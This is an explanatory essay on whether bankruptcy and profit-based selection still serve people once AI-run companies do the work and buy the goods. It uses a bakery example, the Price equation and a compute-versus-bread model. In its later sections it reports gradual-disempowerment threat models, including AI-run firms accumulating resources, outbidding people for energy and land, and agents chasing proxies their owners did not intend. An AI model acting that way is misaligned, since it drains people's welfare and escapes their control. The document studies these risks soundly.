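# Bankruptcy and market competition as error correction when humans are no longer the workers or customers

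## How firms fail and what their failure corrects

Bankruptcy is the legal procedure that deals with the debts and assets of a firm that cannot pay what it owes. It is one of several ways a firm can leave a market. In Germany, almost 190,000 firms closed in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to *Unternehmensschließungen 2025* (Gottschalk, 2026). The U.S. Courts counted 26,941 business bankruptcy filings in the year to June 30, 2026, up 16.9%.

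Many economists regard this turnover as useful because more successful firms can take over the staff, equipment and premises of those that close. Nobody has to decide which firms deserve to survive, so the process might still remove bad firms when AI systems run most companies, even if no person could follow how those companies work. But it developed in an economy where people did the work and bought the products, and it is not obvious what it would correct without them.

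### The failure of one bakery

Suppose a small bakery with one owner sells $40,000 of bread a month. Flour and power cost $12,000, wages $18,000, rent $5,000 and loan payments $3,000, which leaves $2,000. A supermarket with its own ovens opens nearby, and the bakery's sales drop to $32,000. Its flour and power bill falls to $9,600, but wages, rent and loan payments stay the same. The bills now total $35,600, so the bakery is $3,600 short every month. It has $18,000 in the bank, enough to cover the shortfall for five months.

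In the sixth month the owner pays the staff and the bank and lets the flour mill and the landlord wait. The bakery is now insolvent, or close to it. UNCITRAL's *Legislative Guide on Insolvency Law* (2005), a United Nations handbook for lawmakers, gives two tests for insolvency: a debtor generally cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or it owes more than its assets are worth. A bakery that owns its building may have assets worth more than its debts and still be unable to pay Friday's wages, which would make it insolvent by the first test only. After five months of unpaid bills, this bakery is insolvent by both tests. It owes $18,000 to the mill and the landlord and $42,000 to the bank, and everything it owns would sell for $36,000.

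The firm then goes into liquidation. A liquidator takes control, closes the shop and sells its contents. The oven brings $24,000, and the mixers, van and counters bring $12,000. The bank made its loan against the oven, so it has first claim on that $24,000, but it is still owed $18,000. The liquidator's fees take $6,000 of the other $12,000. The remaining $6,000 has to cover $36,000 of claims, with $18,000 owed to the bank and $18,000 to the mill and the landlord together. Creditors of the same rank share in proportion to what they are owed, so each gets a sixth of its claim. In total, the creditors recover $30,000 of their $60,000. The owner loses what she put in, but limited liability means she does not owe the rest unless she guaranteed the loan personally.

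A second baker buys the oven and rents the same premises. She supplies cafés as well as passers-by, and the bakery now covers its costs, taking in $42,000 a month and spending $38,000.

Something similar happened in August 2026, when another bakery firm, Janes Pantry, bought some of the failed Coughlans chain's shops from the liquidators to reopen them under a new name (West, 2026, *Romesh Ranganathan-backed bakery chain part-saved from liquidation*). The case of State Fayre, the oldest kosher bakery in Manchester, is less clear-cut. The company behind it went into liquidation the same month, but the bakery largely survived because the company's director and his wife set up a new company, which bought the shop and took on all 25 employees (Pollock, 2026, *Manchester's oldest kosher bakery saved*).

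### Which steps need a decision

The monthly shortfall and the date on which the $18,000 runs out are matters of arithmetic. The owner's optimism changes neither, and nobody has to understand why people stopped buying the bread to calculate them.

Almost everything after that date depends on somebody's choice, because a firm runs out of money only if nobody gives it more. The owner could have put in her savings or let a baker go. The mill chose to deliver flour on credit for five months. The bank could have lent more, or demanded its money sooner. Schwebel Baking Company, an American firm, moved to liquidate in June 2026 only after it had failed to find new financing or a buyer (Chakraborty, 2026, *Schwebel Baking Company to wind down operations in liquidation move*).

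Governments sometimes keep firms from failing. In Canada, the share of corporations going bankrupt fell from 0.19% in 2019 to 0.15% in 2020, during the pandemic, while the share that closed without a bankruptcy rose from 8.7% to 10.2%. *A profile of corporate exits and insolvencies* (Lafrance-Cooke and McDougall, 2023) reports these figures and notes that the federal budget attributed the avoided failures partly to wage subsidies and other support programs.

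Once a case is open, much of the work is routine. U.S. Courts' *Process*, a public guide to American bankruptcy, describes how a trustee in a Chapter 7 liquidation takes over the debtor's assets, turns them into cash and distributes it to creditors. The typical debtor never sees a judge unless someone objects. The debtor often has almost nothing to sell, and the creditors get nothing.

The alternative is reorganization, which American firms usually seek under Chapter 11. The firm keeps operating while it repays part of its debts and sheds others, under a plan that a court must approve. For the bakery, a plan might close the $3,600 gap by having the bank accept $1,500 a month instead of $3,000, the landlord take $1,000 less in rent, and the staff give up shifts worth $1,100 in wages. But somebody has to judge whether the bakery is worth the sacrifice, and that requires forecasting next year's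 bread sales, not just subtracting costs from revenue. So the claim that markets select firms without anyone judging them is true of how a firm gets into trouble, but much less true of what happens to it afterwards.

### Bankruptcy, closure and displacement

Bankruptcy is also rare. Lafrance-Cooke and McDougall linked the records of Canadian corporations with employees to insolvency filings for 2004 to 2020. In an average year, 9.0% of the corporations exited (stopped having employees) without an insolvency filing that year, about forty times the 0.22% that went bankrupt. Another 0.04% filed a proposal to their creditors, the Canadian counterpart of a reorganization. A year later, 97% of the bankrupt firms were gone, while 55% of those that filed a proposal were still operating.

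Among firms with fewer than ten employees, more than 10% exited each year and about 0.02% went bankrupt. The bakery in the example, with perhaps five employees, would most likely have closed without any formal procedure, and the bank might just have taken the oven. Trustees and lawyers cost money, and a firm with few assets has little to divide among its creditors.

The number of firms that exit is a poor measure of how many fail, because many owners close or sell for reasons unrelated to debt. The owners of Freeport Bakery in Sacramento, for example, are retiring and selling to the owner of another bakery business (Egel, 2026, *Land Park icon Freeport Bakery to be sold to Ettore's Bakery*). In the Canadian data, close to a third of exits came from the most profitable third of firms, though profit was measured as return on assets, which can make a firm with very few assets look very profitable.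 *Business Success*, a 2001 U.S. Census Bureau working paper, found that owners of about a third of closed firms considered the firm a success when it closed.

Displacement by a competitor differs from the other categories because it describes why a firm exits, not how. The number of craft bakeries in Germany fell by 30% in ten years as customers moved to large bakeries and supermarkets, according to an analysis by the food workers' union NGG reported by dpa-AFX (2025). Yet the baking trade's total revenue rose to €21.8 billion in 2023. Some of the firms that gained customers began as craft bakeries and grew into large chains, according to *Branchenanalyse Backgewerbe (inklusive Mühlenwirtschaft)* (Stracke, 2025). This is competitive selection, in which firms that earn and reinvest more grow while others shrink or exit. A displaced baker may go bankrupt, retire without a successor, or carry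 on with a smaller business. Selection can change an industry a great deal without a single bankruptcy, because it also works through the growth of successful firms.

### What counts as an error

Error correction means removing or repairing something that fails by some standard, so what gets corrected depends on the standard. In a 2023 essay for the website Econlib, the economist Art Carden made the usual case that people make mistakes, so a society needs a mechanism to correct them, and in a free market that mechanism is business failure. He reasons that the price a firm pays for its supplies reflects what other buyers would have paid for them. A tire shop that pays $5 for a box of pens has outbid every other potential buyer, and the purchase makes sense only if the pens help bring in more than $5 of tire repairs. A loss means that customers valued the product less than the other things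 its inputs could have been used to make. The bakery's customers, for example, paid $32,000 a month for bread that took $35,600 of flour, power, labor, floor space and credit to make. Carden adds that the prospect of failure also helps by making people think harder before they spend.

"Error" here means only that revenue did not cover cost, so the process can close firms that people would be glad to have and keep firms that harm them. A bakery with excellent bread can fail because a year of roadworks kept customers away. Pensioners may love the bakery, but if they can afford only one loaf a week, they add little to its revenue. A bakery that pours its waste fat down the drain saves the cost of disposal, so it looks better by this standard than a careful one, unless the neighbors whose cellars flood make it pay for the damage.

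Market competition can correct errors with little agreement. Elections and courts can apply almost any standard, but people first have to notice a fault and then agree about it. Suppose the bakery's owner had switched to a cheaper flour and the loaves got worse. To win in court, a customer would have to find a legal duty that the bakery broke, prove the breach and persuade a judge. To fix the problem through an election, enough voters would have to blame someone in office for it on the same day. The bakery's customers don't need to agree on what is wrong. One finds the bread dry, another finds it expensive, and a third likes the supermarket's parking lot. They never meet, but the purchases they each stop making add up to $8,000 a month in lost sales.

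Customers can drive a firm out of business only for faults they can notice. Nobody stops buying bread over a contaminant that will make them ill in twenty years, unless a scientist, a regulator or a court reveals it first.

### Customers, workers and owners

If firms are judged only by whether their revenue covers their costs, the process serves people to the extent that people influence revenue and costs. They do this in three ways.

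The most familiar way people influence firms is by buying things. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could gradually lose their influence over society as AI takes over their roles. Most of this influence is unplanned. People buy the bread they like, which keeps the bakeries that make it in business. Some also use their spending deliberately, through boycotts and purchases on principle.

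Workers influence firms because they can refuse a job or leave it. A bakery with night shifts and a bullying owner has to pay its bakers more than its rivals do or lose them, and either outcome lowers its profits. So working conditions affect a firm's survival even when customers never see them. German bakeries face this pressure. Stracke counts the shortage of staff and skilled workers among the trade's biggest problems, above all for craft bakeries.

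Owners receive the profits and decide what to do with them. An owner can keep a beloved shop open at a loss, close a profitable one, or refuse a line of business she thinks is wrong. She also spends her profits as a customer of other firms.

The routes depend on each other. Most people can buy things because someone pays them to work, and this is central to Kulveit and colleagues' account of why today's economy supplies what people want. Carden assumes the same when he writes that "innumerable consumers vote with the fruit of their labors." If AI systems do the work more cheaply, the workers' route closes, and the customers' route narrows unless people get money from property or the state.

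One question is whether the process still works when AI makes the decisions. Suppose the bakery is an AI-run company, meaning that AI systems make its ordinary business decisions, and software at the bank decides on its loans. The subtraction works as before. But the oven changes hands only if debts still bind, and they might not if an AI-run company could always find new money or move its assets out of reach before its creditors acted.

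The other question is whether the process still serves people, and even a fully favorable answer to the first question would not settle it. The second baker has $4,000 a month left after paying $5,000 in rent. An AI-run company offers the landlord $10,000 a month for the premises, where it wants to put computing equipment. Its only customers are other AI-run companies, so its revenue comes entirely from machine demand, meaning purchases made for the purposes of AI systems or AI-run companies and not for a human consumer. The baker can pay at most $9,000, so she has to leave. Judged by revenue against cost, the process has corrected an error, but the street has lost its bakery. Whether the residents are worse off depends on whether any of the new tenant's profits reach them. If they own shares in the company, or a government taxes it on their behalf, they may be able to buy better bread elsewhere.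 If they have no claim on its profits, nothing in the process makes up for what they lost.

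## Economic theory of what selection on profit favors

Economists have long used the idea that markets select good firms without anyone judging them. Its best-known statement is *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950). Textbooks at the time assumed that firms deliberately choose whatever earns them the most money. Alchian objected that nobody can do this when the future is uncertain, because each choice has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. Suppose a baker can either open a second shop, which might lose $3,000 a month or make $9,000, or supply cafés, which would make between $1,000 and $3,000. The shop looks better on average and the cafés look safer. She can prefer one gamble, but she can't choose by maximizing profit, because either one might turn out to earn more.

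### Success without foresight

Alchian proposed looking at results and ignoring the reasoning behind them. He wrote that "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not earn the highest possible profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

To show how little foresight this takes, he imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer might call them wise, though they were only lucky. If the gas supplies move to another road, some of the stranded travelers can drive on, and traffic patterns change even though nobody has changed route.

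The same reasoning lets an economist predict how an industry will change. Suppose wages rise, and every owner says in a survey that he won't change the size of his staff. Firms that happen to use more machinery and less labor now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive. Over time the average firm uses less labor, even if every owner told the truth. This argument holds even if the decision-makers aren't human and nobody understands them. If electricity became expensive, AI-run companies that happened to use less of it would become more common, regardless of the AIs' goals.

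But survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed the French mathematician Émile Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is back to even. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. So a firm that has lasted a century may have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started.

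Alchian thought that real firms experiment and copy what seems to work for others, rather than act at random. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Some innovation is accidental, as when a baker copies a rival's sourdough badly and ends up with a better loaf. But he doubted that a single firm could find the best course by trial and error. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, the firm can't tell whether its last step was an improvement.

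In a 1953 essay on method, Milton Friedman used this argument to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. Critics had pointed out that businessmen do not make the calculations that economic theory attributes to them. Friedman replied that whatever determines a firm's behavior, whether habit or chance, the firm will prosper and expand if its behavior happens to match what a well-informed profit maximizer would do. Otherwise it will lose resources and survive only if someone outside keeps supplying more. He concluded that economists can treat firms as if they maximized profit. The journal introduction *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) points out that this is a much stronger claim than Alchian's, who expected the survivors to be better than their rivals but not necessarily the best possible.

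### What selection needs

The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim in his doctoral work, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an industry and checked whether selection would leave only profit maximizers. Winter (2016) recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the answer depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994) notes in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter's critique is less well known than Friedman's essay.

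Selection of any kind needs variation. If no firm in an industry maximizes profit, the market can't select one that does. It also couldn't select among companies that all ran the same AI model and made the same decisions.

The differences between firms must also persist. Friedman allowed that chance might determine what a firm does, but his argument fails in that case. Suppose a bakery sets its prices each month by rolling dice. One month it hits on good prices, makes a large profit and expands. The next month it rolls again, and the larger bakery is no more likely to choose well than it was before. Alchian's travelers avoid this problem because each stays on the same road. Firms have routines, staff and equipment that keep their behavior fairly stable. AI-run companies might be more stable, since software can be copied exactly, or less stable, if each new model changes how the company behaves.

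For selection to favor profitable firms, those firms also have to grow. A profitable bakery whose owner spends the profits on holidays stays the same size, so how much owners save affects which firms come to dominate. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Richard Nelson and Winter in which firms invest what they earn. All firms have access to the same technology and prices are fixed, so one way of running a firm is always the most profitable. The firms that use it grow fastest and eventually take over. Outside funding can break the link between profit and growth. In some examples in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), investors who misjudge firms keep funding those that do not maximize profit, and these investors may even get richer over time.

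Finally, selection takes many rounds of growth and failure, and conditions have to stay similar enough for the same firms to keep winning. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often survived because they had become established early. AI might make firms grow and fail faster, but if it made markets change faster to the same degree, there would be no more rounds of selection before conditions changed than there are now.

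Firms can upset these conditions by growing. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, each firm pays for its inputs out of its own past earnings. If the owners are equally patient, firms that maximize profit drive out those that earn consistently lower returns. But as firms grow they produce more, which changes prices and therefore which firms are most profitable. If prices react strongly enough, the economy can cycle without ever settling. In one example, it also produces less than its resources allow.

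Other work gives further reasons to doubt that the survivors are profit maximizers. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can outlast its rivals by giving up some profit, if doing so hurts them more than it hurts the firm. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, also described in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, performance depends on both skill and luck, luck tends to last, and extreme luck is fairly common. Over time, very good results come mostly from luck, and selection can favor less skilled firms. Winter (2008), in *Competition and Selection*, concluded that "maximize or fail" theorems need strong assumptions. Alchian's milder claim depends less on them and is enough for the question here. If firms differ in lasting ways and profitable ones grow, the mix of firms will shift toward the profitable ones,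 even if it never reaches an optimum.

### From profit to welfare

The usual reason to expect profitable firms to be good for people is a separate pair of results from the 1950s, the welfare theorems, which *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) takes as its benchmark for how AI might change markets. According to the first theorem, a competitive market leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. According to the second, any Pareto efficient outcome can come about through trade if people start out owning the right things. When economists apply the theorems to an economy with firms, they normally assume that the firms maximize profit, so Friedman's shortcut matters for welfare as well as for prediction.

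But a Pareto efficient outcome can still be terrible for many people. If a few owners have everything and everyone else is hungry, the situation is efficient because feeding the hungry would leave the owners with less. Under the first theorem, trade leaves no mutual gains unused among people who have something to trade. People who own nothing and whose work nobody wants to buy get none of those gains, and the second theorem helps them only if somebody gives them property first.

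Even people with money might not get what they want if AI agents do their shopping. *An Economy of AI Agents* considers agents that sometimes misjudge what their users prefer. These mistakes don't distort the outcome if each consumer has little effect on prices and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. But agents could easily share the same error. If millions of people used the same shopping agent and it overrated bread with a long shelf life, bakeries that made such bread would grow, even though their customers would have preferred fresher bread.

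### The Price equation

We can state the link between growth and welfare exactly with a formula that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits spread by natural selection. Suppose we could measure each firm's welfare contribution, z, which is what it adds to the lives of customers, workers, neighbors and owners for each dollar of capital it employs. This number could be negative. The firm's fitness, w, is the factor by which its capital multiplies from one year to the next. A firm that grows by 20% has a fitness of 1.2, and one that closes and sells everything has a fitness of 0.

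A type of firm that grows faster than average gains share. Its new share is its old share times its own fitness, divided by the average fitness. If we use the new shares to calculate the average welfare contribution again and subtract the old average, we get:

change in average z due to selection = Cov(w, z) / average w

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and welfare contribution. It is the average, weighted by each type's share, of the type's difference from average fitness multiplied by its difference from average welfare contribution. It is positive if firms that do more for people tend to grow faster, and negative if they tend to grow more slowly.

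Suppose three types of firm each hold a third of the economy's capital. Their welfare contributions are 10, 5 and 0, so the average is 5. The table shows what happens in a year if the most beneficial firms grow fastest, and what happens if the growth factors are reversed.

| Welfare contribution | Growth factor | New share | Reversed growth factor | New share when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
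| 10 | 1.2 | 36.4% | 1.0 | 30.3% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 33.3% | 1.1 | 33.3% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 30.3% | 1.2 | 36.4% |

In the first case, the best type is 0.1 above the average growth factor of 1.1 and 5 above the average welfare contribution, and the product of these differences is 0.5. The worst type is below average by the same amounts, so its product is also 0.5. The middle type is average in both respects, so its product is 0. The covariance is the average of the three products, about 0.333. Dividing it by 1.1 gives 0.303, so the average welfare contribution rises from 5 to about 5.30. With the growth factors reversed, the covariance is −0.333 and the average falls to about 4.70.

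In both cases, firms that grow faster gain share. If the growth factors stay constant for ten years, the average welfare contribution reaches about 7.65 in the first case and drops to about 2.35 in the second.

The average growth factor, by contrast, rises from 1.1 to about 1.106 in both cases. With fixed growth factors, selection can only push this average up, because the types that grow faster gain weight in it. Anyone who judged the two economies by how fast their firms grow would find them equally successful. Stronger competition would make the second case worse. If the growth factors ranged from 0.9 to 1.3 instead of 1.0 to 1.2, the average welfare contribution would fall to about 4.39 in a year instead of 4.70.

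The average can fall without making people worse off. In the second case no type shrinks, and the economy grows by 10%. For every $3 of capital at the start, the total welfare contribution rises from 15 to 15.5 over the year, because the middle type grows and the best type stays the same size. The useless firms take nothing from anyone. But if the firms compete for something in fixed supply, such as premises, land or electricity, the useless ones can grow only by displacing others, which is how the tenant who outbid the baker for her shop did harm. If total capital stayed at $3, the welfare contribution would fall to about 14.1.

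### When selection has no effect

The covariance between firms' growth and their welfare contributions is zero if all firms grow at the same rate or all contribute the same amount. In either case, selection changes nothing. For example, if all firms are equally harmful, bankruptcies don't reduce the harm, because each one makes room for another firm of the same kind.

Selection also uses up the variation it depends on. After thirty years in the first case, the best type holds about 93% of the capital, and the yearly gain has fallen from 0.30 to about 0.03. Further improvement requires new variation.

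The formula also shows why Winter's conditions matter for welfare. Suppose the owners of the best firms spend all their profits, so that the growth factors are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0. The covariance is then zero and the average stays at 5, although the best firms are still the most profitable. Or suppose the growth factors start as in the first case but reverse after five years. By the tenth year the average is back at 5.

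If firms don't keep their traits, we need the full Price equation, which has a second term for changes within firms:

total change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w + E(w × change in z) / average w

E stands for the average across firms, weighted by their share of capital. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) uses a similar split to estimate how much of the change in the rules of online communities comes from selection and how much from everything else. Suppose the welfare contributions of the three types of firm are reassigned at random every year, so that each type returns to 5 on average. The first term is still +0.303, because the firms that did most for people grew fastest, but the second term is −0.303, which cancels the gain.

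The second term also covers imitation, which can do harm even when selection is helping. Suppose the middle firms in the first case copy others that save money by pouring waste down the drain, and their welfare contribution drops from 5 to 4. Selection raises the average by 0.303 and imitation lowers it by 0.333, leaving it at about 4.97. A count of growing and failing firms would miss this decline because it happened inside firms that survived.

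### What the equation leaves unexplained

The Price equation is true by arithmetic for any population and any trait, so it can't be wrong about the economy, but it also can't explain why some firms grow faster than others. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019), a review of evolutionary theory and experiments with microbes, notes that the Price equation and the related replicator equation both describe selection once the fitness values are known, but that neither gives a reason for choosing those values. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies the Price equation to firms and the governance of AI, treats the equation's lack of causal assumptions as an advantage.

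A forecast requires knowing why quality and growth covary, which the covariance alone does not show. Suppose good bakeries in a town grow faster than bad ones. Residents might taste the difference and pay for it, or the good bakeries might be on the main road, where roadworks have lowered rents this year. The covariance could be the same in both cases. If residents lost their incomes, it would disappear in the first case but might continue in the second until the roadworks ended.

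So a strong link between profit and human welfare in past data would not show that the link will last. Today's covariance reflects, among other things, what people buy, which jobs they refuse and what owners do with their profits. If AI systems became the main workers and customers, the growth factors would depend on different purchases and costs, while the welfare contributions would still measure effects on people. The equation would still hold, but the covariance could be positive, zero or negative. To predict its sign, we need a model of who earns money in such an economy and what they spend it on.

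## Models in which people no longer work but still buy and own

The gradual disempowerment thesis of Kulveit and colleagues is the best-known account of who would earn and spend money in an economy run by AI. They argue that economies have served people fairly well because economies could not run without people. Companies need staff and governments need taxpayers, which gives people influence beyond their votes and purchases. People would lose that influence if AI systems took over most of the work.

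Under this thesis, each company replaces staff because AI is cheaper, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't. AI systems don't have to rebel or malfunction for this to happen. Because competition drives the change, there is little reason to expect competition to reverse it. Companies that grow rich this way can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to step in. In terms of the Price equation, the prediction is that the covariance between firms' growth and their contributions to welfare will shrink and may turn negative.

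*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this thesis and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for important tasks, those people would keep their bargaining power.

### Owners with loyal AI agents

People who don't work can still own land and shares. If AI systems do what their owners want, the profits go to people, who spend them on things they like. The strongest reply to the thesis is that owners' spending could keep the covariance positive even if nobody had a job.

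In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why the future wouldn't be fairly decentralized, with "plenty of human ownership to boot", given that people were already cloning the Chinese AI model DeepSeek for very little money. He added that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He saw no good argument that AI systems would collude against people either.

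In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered that the thesis doesn't depend on collusion. An owner who insists on approving decisions slows her company down, and it loses to companies whose owners let AI act alone. He expects many AI systems to become independent economic agents that nobody owns in practice. This is a good argument that owners will lose control of everyday decisions, but a weaker one that they will lose the profits. Many shareholders today don't follow their companies' decisions and still receive dividends. For people to lose the profits, AI systems would have to own assets themselves, or somebody would have to stop honoring the shareholders' claims.

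David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed this possibility in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the wealth it created went to other people. Duvenaud worries that others might not respect the property rights of people who neither produce anything nor make decisions, although he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how this would happen. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats missed out by mostly not taking part in the new industries, whereas a person with shares in AI companies owns part of the new source of wealth. It fits better for someone who owns a house and some savings.

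Another proposal is to give everyone an AI representative loyal to them personally. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that this would help, and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers it one of the best approaches. But companies and states would have representatives too, and they could pay for more computing power. Someone who sues a large corporation today faces better lawyers than her own, but those lawyers are human and she might outsmart them. Kulveit would bet against a cheap AI model facing the best one money can buy. A corporation's AI agents can also work toward one goal, while the agents of a million individuals have to coordinate on behalf of people who want different things. He concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering them. Kulveit also says there is no good theory of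 how differences in cognitive power affect the outcome of negotiations, so it is unclear how far behind the weaker side would fall.

An excellent representative can make sure that a person's money buys the bread she wants, but even it has little to bargain with on her behalf if she has neither a job nor property.

### Human purchases as the goal of production

If people do have money, an economy without workers could in principle serve them well. McAllester (2026) shows how in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, using a theorem that the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich published in 1939. Kantorovich was developing mathematical methods for planning production, but his theorem also explains the role of profits and losses in a market.

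McAllester imagines an economy in which people neither make goods nor manage companies. It consists of processes, each of which turns certain goods into others and can run at a higher or lower rate. Nature supplies some goods, such as land, and he calls this supply the endowment. The amount of a good that is left over for consumers is:

net output = endowment + sum over processes of rate × (output per unit − input per unit)

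The goal is to maximize the total value of what people buy, which is the net output of each good multiplied by the price people pay for it, added up across all goods. Goods that consumers never buy, such as engines that go straight into cars, add nothing to this total themselves and matter only because they help to make consumer goods.

According to the theorem, no small change can improve a production plan if and only if we can give each of these intermediate goods a "shadow price" such that every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. A good's shadow price is the amount that one more unit of it would add to the value of people's purchases. A process that loses money at these prices should stop, because its inputs could make more of what people want elsewhere. A planner could calculate such a plan. Companies could also reach it by expanding when they make profits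 and closing when they make losses, in which case bankruptcy helps the economy find the best plan without anyone knowing what that plan is.

The theorem describes an end state but doesn't guarantee that the economy will reach it. McAllester notes that the prices people pay change with output, so anyone who adjusts production step by step has to keep measuring them. A plan that small changes can't improve might also be worse than a very different one. And the goal gives more weight to a rich person's preferences than to a poor person's. McAllester sets this problem aside, but he thinks prices would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income.

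### Bread, energy and compute

Suppose an economy has 100 units of energy a year, and people buy only bread, at a fixed price of $1 a loaf. An old bakery can turn a unit of energy into 2 loaves. A data center can turn a unit of energy into a unit of compute (computing power), and an automated bakery can turn a unit of compute into 3 loaves. The economy makes the most bread by sending all its energy through the data center to the automated bakery. One more unit of energy then yields 3 more loaves, so its shadow price is $3. Compute is also worth $3 a unit.

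At these prices the old bakery pays $3 for energy that it uses to make $2 worth of bread, so it fails. That is the right result by the standard of the people who buy bread, because the economy makes 300 loaves a year without the old bakery and would make 250 if the old bakery used half of the energy.

Now a machine buyer arrives that wants compute for its own purposes and will pay $4 a unit for as much as it can get. Data centers that pay $3 for energy can then make a profit, so they bid against each other until energy also costs $4. The table shows each company's profit on one unit of input.

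| Company | Without the machine buyer | With the machine buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Old bakery | $2 − $3 = −$1 | $2 − $4 = −$2 |
| Data center | $3 − $3 = $0 | $4 − $4 = $0 |
| Automated bakery | $3 − $3 = $0 | $3 − $4 = −$1 |

The automated bakery fails too, and nobody makes bread, although the value of the economy's output has risen from $300 to $400. If machine purchases count toward the goal, the theorem still applies and closing the automated bakery corrects an error, but by the bread buyers' standard the economy has closed its best bakery. McAllester avoids this result by assuming that only human purchases count. In a real market, a data center's operator has no reason to ask what a customer wants the compute for.

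But as bread became scarce, customers would bid the price above $1, and at $1.33 a loaf the automated bakery would break even again. The old bakery would need $2. How much bread people get then depends on how much money they have. Suppose they spend $300 a year on bread whatever it costs, and machine buyers spend a fixed amount on compute.

| Machine buyers' spending | Price of compute | Price of bread | Loaves people get |
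|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3 | $1.00 | 300 |
| $100 | $4 | $1.33 | 225 |
| $300 | $6 | $2.00 | 150 |
| $2,700 | $30 | $10.00 | 30 |

People's share of the energy equals their share of total spending. In the last row, they account for a tenth of spending and get a tenth of the bread they used to. Yet the remaining bakeries all break even. A count of bankruptcies would show some closures while the industry shrank and none afterward.

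Whether people end up poorer depends on who owns the energy. No one in this economy earns wages, and companies that break even have no profits to pay out, so everything buyers spend goes to the owners of the energy. If people own it all, the machine buyer can't price them out. At $4 a unit, their energy earns them $400, just enough to buy 300 loaves at $1.33 each.

### Where machine buyers get their money

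A company that buys compute might serve human customers. If a laboratory uses each unit of compute to make a dose of medicine that people buy for $4, its demand for compute comes from people rather than machines. The bakery's failure then reflects what people with money prefer, though people who can barely afford bread may still suffer.

Investors or lenders might also fund the machine buyer. If it spends $100 a year and earns nothing, it will run out of money, as the bakery with $18,000 in the bank did, unless someone keeps refinancing it. Once it runs out, energy becomes cheaper and bread production recovers, so in this case bankruptcy does correct the error by the bread buyers' standard.

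AI-run companies could also sell things to each other, but this alone doesn't keep them going, because the group pays $100 a year to outside owners of energy. To survive, the group must either sell something to those owners or own some energy itself. If it owns 25 of the 100 units and the price is $4 per unit, it earns $100 a year and can spend that amount on compute every year indefinitely without any human customers.

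So machine demand can last only if machines own property, or if human owners let their AI systems spend as they see fit. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI-run corporations, accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources and that AI systems might come to control a large part of the economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how human owners' money could become machine demand without any change of ownership. AI agents use real resources to meet targets that their owners can measure, but miss what the owners wanted. The paper calls the result "counterfeit utility" and warns of a "Hollow Economy" with high output that does people little good. For example, an owner might tell an agent to make her company as large as possible and never benefit from its size.

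### Owners who spend and companies that reinvest

Even if people start out owning a great deal, their share of wealth can shrink. In Blume and Easley's work on selection, if two investors earn the same return, the one who saves more ends up with nearly all the wealth. Investing well can make up for spending more, but only up to a point.

Suppose a person and an AI-run company each start with $1 million and earn 5% a year. The person spends 3% of her wealth every year, so her wealth grows by 2%, while the company reinvests everything. After 100 years she has about $7.2 million and the company has $131.5 million. Her share of the total has fallen from half to about 5%, but she is about seven times richer, and her yearly spending has risen from $30,000 to about $217,000. To keep up with the company while spending 3%, she would have to earn 8% a year, which is hard if everyone has equally good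 AI advisers. A company that could copy itself might grow faster than 5%.

Whether she is better off depends on what she wants to buy. If bread and medicine cost the same or less, she lives much better than before. But if the price of land rises in line with total wealth, her $7.2 million buys only about a tenth as much land as her first million did. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point with a formal model. As AI systems stop depending on people, the gains from trade with people go to zero, and an AI that can outbid people for land, energy and materials reduces what they can keep if bargaining fails. People might need only a small fraction of a very large economy, but they would still have to be able to keep that fraction.

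In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud expects the trouble to come late. For a long time, people might enjoy cheap goods and luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. Once that economy has doubled enough times, land or power becomes scarce and people have to compete for it. Someone who already owns an acre doesn't have to outbid anyone, so the saving example alone doesn't show that she will lose it. Duvenaud's fear for her is political. He fears that others will come to see her as "criminally decadent" for using so much land and energy on a few human brains.

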